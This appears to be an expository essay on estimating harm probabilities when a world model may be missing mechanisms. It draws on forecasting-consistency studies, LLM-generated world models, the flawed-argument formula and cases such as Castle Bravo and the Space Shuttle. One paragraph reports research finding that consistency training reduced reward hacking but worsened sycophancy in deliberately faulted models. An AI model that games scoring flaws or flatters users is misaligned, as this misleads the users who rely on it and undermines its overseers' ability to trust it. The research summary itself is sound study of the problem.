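Across 15 newer models, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. By their measure, the least coherent model was about 100 times worse than the most coherent, although the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

These are correlations across models, and they arise partly because better models tend to do well at both, although *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger models are not always more consistent. A high correlation helps someone choose between forecasters, but it doesn't show that a particular answer is right. The forecasters answered questions about fairly ordinary events, so the correlation may not hold for very rare ones.

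Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model's forecasts consistent also makes them more accurate. They replaced contradictory forecasts with the nearest consistent ones under their betting measure. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to repair them, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Forecasts can pass consistency checks without being accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, and Andrews and Sarkar point out that somebody who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

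*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which can't both be right. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true values are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

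They tested several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts:

| Repair | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile them | +4.0% |
| A small model trained to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them | −9.3% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| The same, with the reasoning but no training penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% |

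The first two repairs removed every contradiction, and one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model did best, but its accuracy improved just as much without the penalty for inconsistency. Most of the gain seems to have come from rereading the evidence. Similarly, when two answers about a harm probability contradict each other, that is a reason to look at why they differ, and averaging them is a poor substitute.

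### World models written by language models

Language models can also write whole world models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how good these are. The researchers gave five language models written descriptions of situations and asked for a formal model of each, specifying who takes part, what they can do, what may follow and with what probability, and what each participant observes. For nine simple games, the researchers had written reference models. Each language model had three attempts at each game, which gave 135 world models.

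A mechanical audit first checked that each one was well formed. The comparison with the reference then paired up players, states and actions, so that a different name or order cost nothing. It followed both models for up to three steps from the start and scored how well they agreed on what follows each action, how probable it is, and where the game ends. Dividing this score by the reference's score against itself gives *coverage*, the share of the reference that the new model reproduces. Dividing it by the new model's score against itself gives *precision*, the share of the new model that the reference supports. The structural F1 combines them:

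F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

A model that reproduces 80% of the reference, but has only 20% of its own structure in common with it, scores 0.32.

| Language model | Passed the audit, of 27 | Mean coverage | Mean precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
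| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

Of the 135 models, 134 passed the audit, but only 28 of those 134 matched the reference exactly. The mean F1 was 0.366 and the median 0.178. An automated checklist of things each model should include or avoid did not help distinguish them, because all 135 passed it.

The main error was adding structure. The rules of one game allowed two bid levels and explicitly ruled out inventing others. Claude Opus 5 wrote a well-formed model of the game with four levels and 101 states, and the model scored 0.04. Someone who used it to plan would be choosing among strategies that the real game doesn't allow.

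In open-ended situations, such as dividing scarce resources between people with conflicting interests, four of the five language models made the opposite error. They mostly left things out, with high precision (0.77 to 0.86) and low coverage (0.21 to 0.38). Djaffal and colleagues used a cruder comparison here, with references built from lists of criteria, and the scores are not comparable with those for the games. Even so, this result is more worrying for harm probabilities, because a chemical plant is closer to an open-ended situation than to a game with fixed rules, and the flaw in the plant's world model is an omission.

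Repeating a request also changed the result. Only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference on all three attempts. An analyst who computes a harm probability from a single generated world model should at least generate several more and see how much the probability changes.

### Why a reasonable model can score badly

Modellers can often formalize a situation in more than one sensible way. One modeller at the plant might have a single state for "pressure over the alarm limit", while another splits it into "slightly over" and "far over". Both models can give the same release probability, but the extra states would lower the comparison score. When Djaffal and colleagues tested their method on hand-written models, one scored only 0.68 because it branched more finely than the reference, although they judged that it missed almost nothing.

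They suspect that the same thing affected the main results. Mean F1 varied more between games, from 0.10 to 0.63, than between language models. When all five language models disagree with the reference on the same game, the game probably allows several reasonable descriptions. They plan to compare models by whether their behavior matches, which should reduce the penalty for splitting a state in two.

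They note other limits. The benchmark is small, and all its situations are symbolic, with discrete states and no continuous physics. The comparison misses any difference that appears after three steps. People have not yet checked the judgements about meaning, and they did not measure whether the structural errors led to worse plans or wrong safety estimates.

A high score can also be misleading. Suppose a correct model of the plant has 100 transitions that count equally, and a second model omits only the transition for the maintenance error. The second model's coverage is 0.99, its precision is 1 and its F1 is 0.995, yet its release probability is 101 times too low. If the reference lacks the maintenance error, a model that correctly includes it will score lower.

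So the list of differences between the models matters more than the score that summarizes them. For each difference, an engineer can ask which model is right and whether the difference changes the release probability. The list will miss anything that all the models omit, and correlated errors make such shared omissions more likely.

### The levels of world model in Guaranteed Safe AI

The safety ranking of world models by Dalrymple and colleagues has six levels:

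| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned model that generates causal models with probabilities, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
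| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None: the safety specification has to hold in every possible world |

A single system can combine levels, for example by using a stronger model of its sensors than of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues think programs written by language models could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. The game results suggest that auditors have to examine how a program represents the world, since nearly all of the programs would pass a mechanical audit.

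The Level 2 credence test is the most useful idea here for finding missing mechanisms. Suppose a learner has produced many causal models of the plant, each with a probability. The plant's safety engineers write down their own account of how a release could happen, including the maintenance error, and look up the probability the learner gives it. If that probability is close to zero, the learner lacks a mechanism that the engineers know about. A coherence test could never show this, because it uses only the learner's own answers. The credence test also partly tests realizability, by checking whether one particular theory is on the learner's list.

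The credence needed depends on the decision. Suppose the guardrail averages over the models and stops the plant when the probability of a release reaches 10⁻⁵ a day. A credence of 1% in the maintenance error gives a release probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the plant keeps running. The guardrail doesn't stop it until the credence reaches about 9%. A learner could therefore assign the experts' theory a credence of several percent and still act as if it were false.

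The engineers also have to decide which models count as the same theory as theirs. Any learner that considers many variants will give almost no probability to a model with exactly their failure rates. So they should add up the probability of every model in which one maintenance job can disable both safety systems, and recognizing those models raises the matching problem again.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using models from the scientific literature. A learner trained on that literature will probably recognize them, so experts' unpublished theories would be a harder test. Either way, the test covers only mechanisms that somebody has thought of.

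### Tuning models until they agree

When a check finds that models disagree, adjusting them until they agree can hide the error. Suppose the plant's owner adjusts the world model, which gives 10⁻⁶ a day, and the second team's simulator, which gives 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, until both give about 10⁻⁵. That figure is still ten times too low, but two models now appear to support it. The adjustment has also removed the factor of 101 between them, which would have prompted somebody to check the maintenance records.

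Consistency training teaches a language model to agree with itself. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods of it on 108 models they had deliberately given a fault. The training usually reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. But every method made sycophancy, measured as confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, worse more often than better. They argue that the training suppresses faults that come and go between answers and can reinforce faults that are stable. This is only part of the explanation, because simply fine-tuning on a model's own outputs accounted for much of the improvement. Still, leaving out the maintenance error is an extremely stable fault, since it affects every answer in the same way.

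Some researchers nevertheless want developers to train for consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models appear only when one compares answers to related questions. They recommend also training on real data or external rewards to prevent trivial solutions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that a pretrained model's extensive knowledge helps keep the process from making the model coherent but false. That is a fair reply for errors that the training data contradict. But the plant's 2,000 quiet days don't contradict a model that leaves out maintenance errors, so the omission could survive any amount of such training.

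Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency checks may learn to pass them without forecasting any better. Developers who train for consistency should keep some of the checks out of training. They should also save each model's original answers, so that whoever judges the harm probability can see where the models disagreed before tuning.

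## Stating a harm probability that includes model failure

None of the checks can prove that the plant's world model is complete, yet somebody has to decide whether the controller may run. The harm probability used in that decision should include the chance that the model is wrong. The formula is one line of probability theory, but good numbers to put into it are hard to find.

### The formula for a flawed argument

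Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors can make mistakes, so their figure is really the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about 1,000 times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed. The same correction would barely change a risk of 10%.

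Ord and colleagues split A into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculation is correct. P(A) is the product of their probabilities, each given the parts before it. For the plant, the theory is the physics and chemistry of gas under pressure, the model is the world model, and the calculation is the rare-event simulation. Numerical checks can bring the probability of a correct calculation close to 1. But if the world model has only an 80% chance of being adequate, P(A) can't exceed 0.8, however many runs the engineer adds.

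### How often arguments are flawed

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues collect error rates from published research and from work where people have strong reasons to get their sums right:

| Kind of error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Retraction of a biomedical paper | 0.006% observed, but an estimated 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones |
| Wrong dose when hospital staff give a drug | About 1% to 2% |
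| Flawed statistical result in *Nature* or the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
| Error in a working spreadsheet | About 88% |

None of these is the chance that a safety estimate is badly wrong. Most of the flawed statistics were rounding or copying mistakes, which may not have affected any conclusion, while many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues conclude that one in 1,000 is, if anything, optimistic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis, suggests one in 10 or one in 100 for the safety assessment of a particle collider.

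A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The safety case argued that an AI system could not give attackers meaningful help with cyberattacks, and the part examined had seven components that all had to hold. If errors in the components are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future, although several separate arguments for the same claim would make it easier. They found the numbers difficult to justify, but producing them improved the safety case.

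They obtained some of their probabilities by having language models simulate a panel of experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this can be circular when the risk comes from AI, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. A guardrail that used its own predictor to estimate the predictor's chance of being wrong would have the same problem.

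### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. Before it started, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A safety analysis by Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against this, each covering the possibility that the ones before it failed:

- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
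- Black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made them too, and the charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived.
- If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure, but they ask how reliable the arguments would have to be. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, limiting expected deaths to 1,000 means the probability of disaster can be at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They find no basis for such a low figure and want further work before anyone relies on the report. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which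 applies the same formula, adds that if one supporting paper proved unsound, the safety argument would depend on only three observed stars.

The collider has since run for years without harming the Earth. That is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been one in ten million.

The safety report for RHIC, an older collider in New York State, relied on an estimate that the chance of disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which took about 30 steps to derive. Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and got a bound of 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the original. The original argument was unsound, but there was no sign that its flaw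 had hidden a danger.

### Whether the added terms are only guesses

Ord and colleagues agree that nobody is likely to have accurate values for P(not A) and P(X | not A), but they argue that crude values are enough to show that the report's figure can't be taken at face value. A physicist who leaves out the second term to keep guesses out of a careful calculation is still guessing that the term is zero. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

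This is a good reason not to use the report's figure unchanged, but it doesn't supply a better one. P(X | not A) might be one in 1,000 or one in a trillion, and the total changes with it. The formula is more useful when observations limit the second term. At the plant, 2,000 days without a release make a daily release probability above 0.0015 unlikely, whatever the world model omits.

The allowance for model failure has to reflect what the particular action could set off, compared with doing nothing. If a guardrail with a threshold of 10⁻⁵ added 2 × 10⁻⁵ to every harm estimate, it would block every action. Ord and colleagues address a similar objection, that the formula could seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. They answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so,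 and the two risks cancel.

### Castle Bravo and the Space Shuttle

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, in the Castle Bravo test. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Other accounts give slightly different predictions, but all are far too low. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the fuel contained 40% lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7. The designers' model left lithium-7 out of the reactions, but it produced most of the energy, according to Ord and colleagues. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, and a Japanese fisherman died. The designers understood the underlying physics and knew the stakes were high, but their model still lacked the most important reaction.

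Space Shuttle managers misjudged a probability by much more. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report on a NASA study of the shuttle's early years. Managers at the time put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The study put the chance at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

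The figure of 1 in 9 also comes from a model, and it may be too high. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, finds that the risk did not improve appreciably in the first 25 flights. The shuttle completed its first 24 flights safely, which would have had only about a 6% chance of happening if the risk were 1 in 9 per flight. Even if the figure is too high, Hamlin's account of how the risk changed is useful. Successful flights did little to reduce the risk, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the losses of Challenger and Columbia revealed those causes. collectSPACE quotes the shuttle programme's manager as saying that there was no way to know the real risk at the time. That may be true of the exact figure, but the engineers' estimates were far closer than the managers'.

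A calculation can also fail because the background theory is incomplete. Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat through rock to estimate the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, more than 100 times too low. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive heating, which nobody knew about then, so expert review could not have added it to his model.

These cases show that careful people can leave out something decisive, but not how often they do. Writers choose such examples because the calculations failed. Few people remember the bomb tests that gave roughly the predicted yield, so we don't have the total number of calculations needed to work out a base rate. That would require a list of calculations drawn up before anyone knew which had failed.

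Rocket launches come closer, because their records include the successes. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed significantly more often in their early flights than risk assessments predicted. The assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after tests and flights have exposed many of its early faults, so Cross and Vesely estimate the failure probability from past launches instead. A new AI system is in a similar position, but it has no comparable set of records.

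### Combining the evidence for the plant

Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 0.2 that something missing from the plant's world model causes a release on one day in 10,000. This is a judgement, which the historical cases can't supply. If the model is complete, the release probability is 10⁻⁶ a day. If it isn't, the probability is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. The formula gives

0.8 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.2 × (1.01 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

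The 2,000 days without a release lower the probability of a missing mechanism from 0.2 to about 0.17 and lower the estimate to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

Now suppose that the second team's simulator also lacks the mechanism and gives 10⁻⁶. If there is no such mechanism, this is what the engineer would expect. If there is one, an independent team would miss it with probability 0.2, say. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a missing mechanism is then

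(0.17 × 0.2) / (0.17 × 0.2 + 0.83) ≈ 0.039.

If the two teams' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second team's chance of missing it rises to 0.68 under the formula for correlated misses, and the same calculation gives 0.12.

| Evidence | Probability of a missing mechanism | Release probability per day |
|---|---|---|
| World model taken at face value | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Engineer's prior judgement | 0.2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
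| With 2,000 days without a release | 0.17 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| With a second simulator, independent errors | 0.039 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| With a second simulator, correlation 0.6 | 0.12 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the guardrail's threshold is 10⁻⁵, it lets the plant run when the errors are independent and stops it when their correlation is 0.6, with the decision changing at about 0.35. More runs of the world model would not help, because its 10% sampling error is already too small to affect the decision. The engineer would learn more by asking what data, code and assumptions the two teams shared. A single maintenance record showing both safety systems disabled would outweigh the second simulator's agreement.

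In this example the missing mechanism is real, so stopping the plant is the right decision. The estimate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ is still only about one-eighth of the real release probability, because any average over both possibilities is too low when the mechanism exists. A guardrail that used the Bayesian harm bound, with the maintenance theory still in its plausible set, would use 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ and stop the plant in both cases.

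### How much the assumptions matter

The engineer chose both the prior and the rate of one release in 10,000 days. The next table varies them but keeps the 2,000 quiet days and the second simulator that lacks the mechanism. In each cell, the first number assumes independent errors and the second assumes a correlation of 0.6. All are daily release probabilities in millionths, and on this scale the guardrail's threshold is 10.

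| Prior probability of a missing mechanism | Causes a release 1 day in 100,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 or 1.3 | 1.9 or 3.8 | 2.4 or 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 or 2.4 | 4.9 or 13 | 7.7 or 23 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 or 5.0 | 15 or 37 | 27 or 85 |

The estimates differ by a factor of nearly 80, while the sampling error is 10%. But the decision varies less than the estimates do. The plant may run in every cell with a prior of 0.05, and must stop in two of the three cells with a prior of 0.5. Independence changes the decision only when the prior is 0.2 and the rate is at least one day in 10,000.

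The quiet days also limit how much the choice of rate can matter. A mechanism that caused frequent releases would probably have caused one already, while one that caused them very rarely would add little to the risk. With a prior of 0.2 and no second simulator, the estimate is at most about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ whatever rate the engineer chooses, even if the engineer spreads the 0.2 over many possible rates. So an engineer who can defend the prior doesn't have to know the rate. The record provides much less evidence about whether a rare mechanism exists, so the prior remains mostly a judgement.

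### What a report should contain

A single number would hide all of this. The plant's report could instead look like this:

| Item | Entry for the plant |
|---|---|
| Harm event and conditions | Toxic release on a given day, with the present controller and maintenance procedure |
| Model probability, with sampling error | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, 95% interval 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Factors tested on real data | Disturbance: 0.05 in the model, 0.04 to 0.06 from the data. Alarm after a disturbance: 0.05 in the model, 0.016 to 0.11 from the data |
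| Factors not tested | Relief system engages (0.04), relief system fails to cope (0.01) |
| Checks failed | None, but the two simulators may share errors |
| Allowance for missing mechanisms | Probability 0.039 to 0.12 of a mechanism that causes a release on one day in 10,000, starting from the safety engineer's prior of 0.2 |
| Estimate with the allowance | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Upper bound from the plant's record alone | 0.0015, with 95% confidence |

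The model probability, the estimate with the allowance and the upper bound have different uses. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on modelling AI risks, note that a model which covers only some scenarios may in effect give a lower bound. This can help people compare precautions but is much less suitable for showing that a system is safe. If the plant's model is right about the route it includes, 10⁻⁶ is a lower bound on the release probability. A lower bound above the guardrail's threshold would be a good reason to stop the plant, but one below it is no reason to let the plant run, because the actual probability could still be above the threshold.

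For AI misuse, developers can test some factors with controlled trials, such as one measuring how much better novice hackers do at a task when they can use an AI model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the risk model's estimate before adding them to the risk model. They also recommend listing the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for each assumption, and updating the risk model both at regular intervals and when something important changes. For the plant, a new version of the controller or a new maintenance contractor should prompt an update.

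The plant's estimated range extends from below the threshold to above it, so the report should give the whole range and state that the decision depends on how independent the two simulators are. Picking 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ because the guardrail needs a single input would assume a degree of independence without evidence.

The report should give no harm probability when no real observations limit how often something outside the model could cause the harm, for example because the action is new. P(X | not A) could then be almost anything. The report should say that no estimate has adequate support, and the guardrail should treat the action as if it were over the threshold, which will block some harmless actions. Leaving out the number need not hide the belief about risk that any decision to act implies, because people can make that decision openly as a judgement, whereas a figure of 10⁻⁶ from an untested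 model would make it look like a measurement.

### Fixed requirements in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators already do without a probability estimate in some cases. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that evacuation equipment is exempt from the usual probability limits because too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

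For most systems, the guidance does limit the average probability of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, confirming this from experience would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. The FAA considers numerical analysis alone generally insufficient, because the process of analysis is variable and uncertain. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. A manufacturer can disregard a single failure only if any experienced person would agree that it would not happen, and may not use probabilities to argue this.

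The FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless someone can show they are independent, and it lists maintenance errors among the possible common causes. The same rule at the chemical plant would prohibit any arrangement in which one maintenance job can disable both the alarm and the relief system. The rule would apply whether the engineers expected this to happen once in 27 years or once in 2,700. The owner could comply by fitting a lock that keeps either system on while the other is off. The owner wouldn't have to estimate how often mechanics make mistakes, but someone would still have to notice that one job can affect both systems.

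Nuclear regulators also combine the two approaches. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) covers changes that a plant's owner wants to make to its licence. Any calculated increase in risk must be small, and the plant must also meet existing regulations unless it has an exemption, keep several layers of protection and sufficient safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change. The NRC says it could have chosen a more lenient policy but decided against it because of uncertainties and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

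In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that all five industries they reviewed combine fixed and probabilistic requirements, and they recommend combining them for AI. Fixed requirements oblige a nuclear plant to withstand a set list of severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions, and an airliner to be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Such lists can also be incomplete. According to Touzet and colleagues, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors that had been hard to predict with the fixed approach and that probabilistic models were better suited to describe.

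It is hard to impose fixed requirements on the inside of today's AI systems because developers train them instead of designing each part, and so can't show that a given behaviour is impossible. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. In the meantime, engineers can put fixed requirements on the equipment around an AI system. A mechanical relief valve that the plant's controller cannot close will work whatever the controller does, unless a mechanic has disabled it. It is harder to find an equivalent barrier for an AI system that gives advice, because the harm depends on what people do with the advice.
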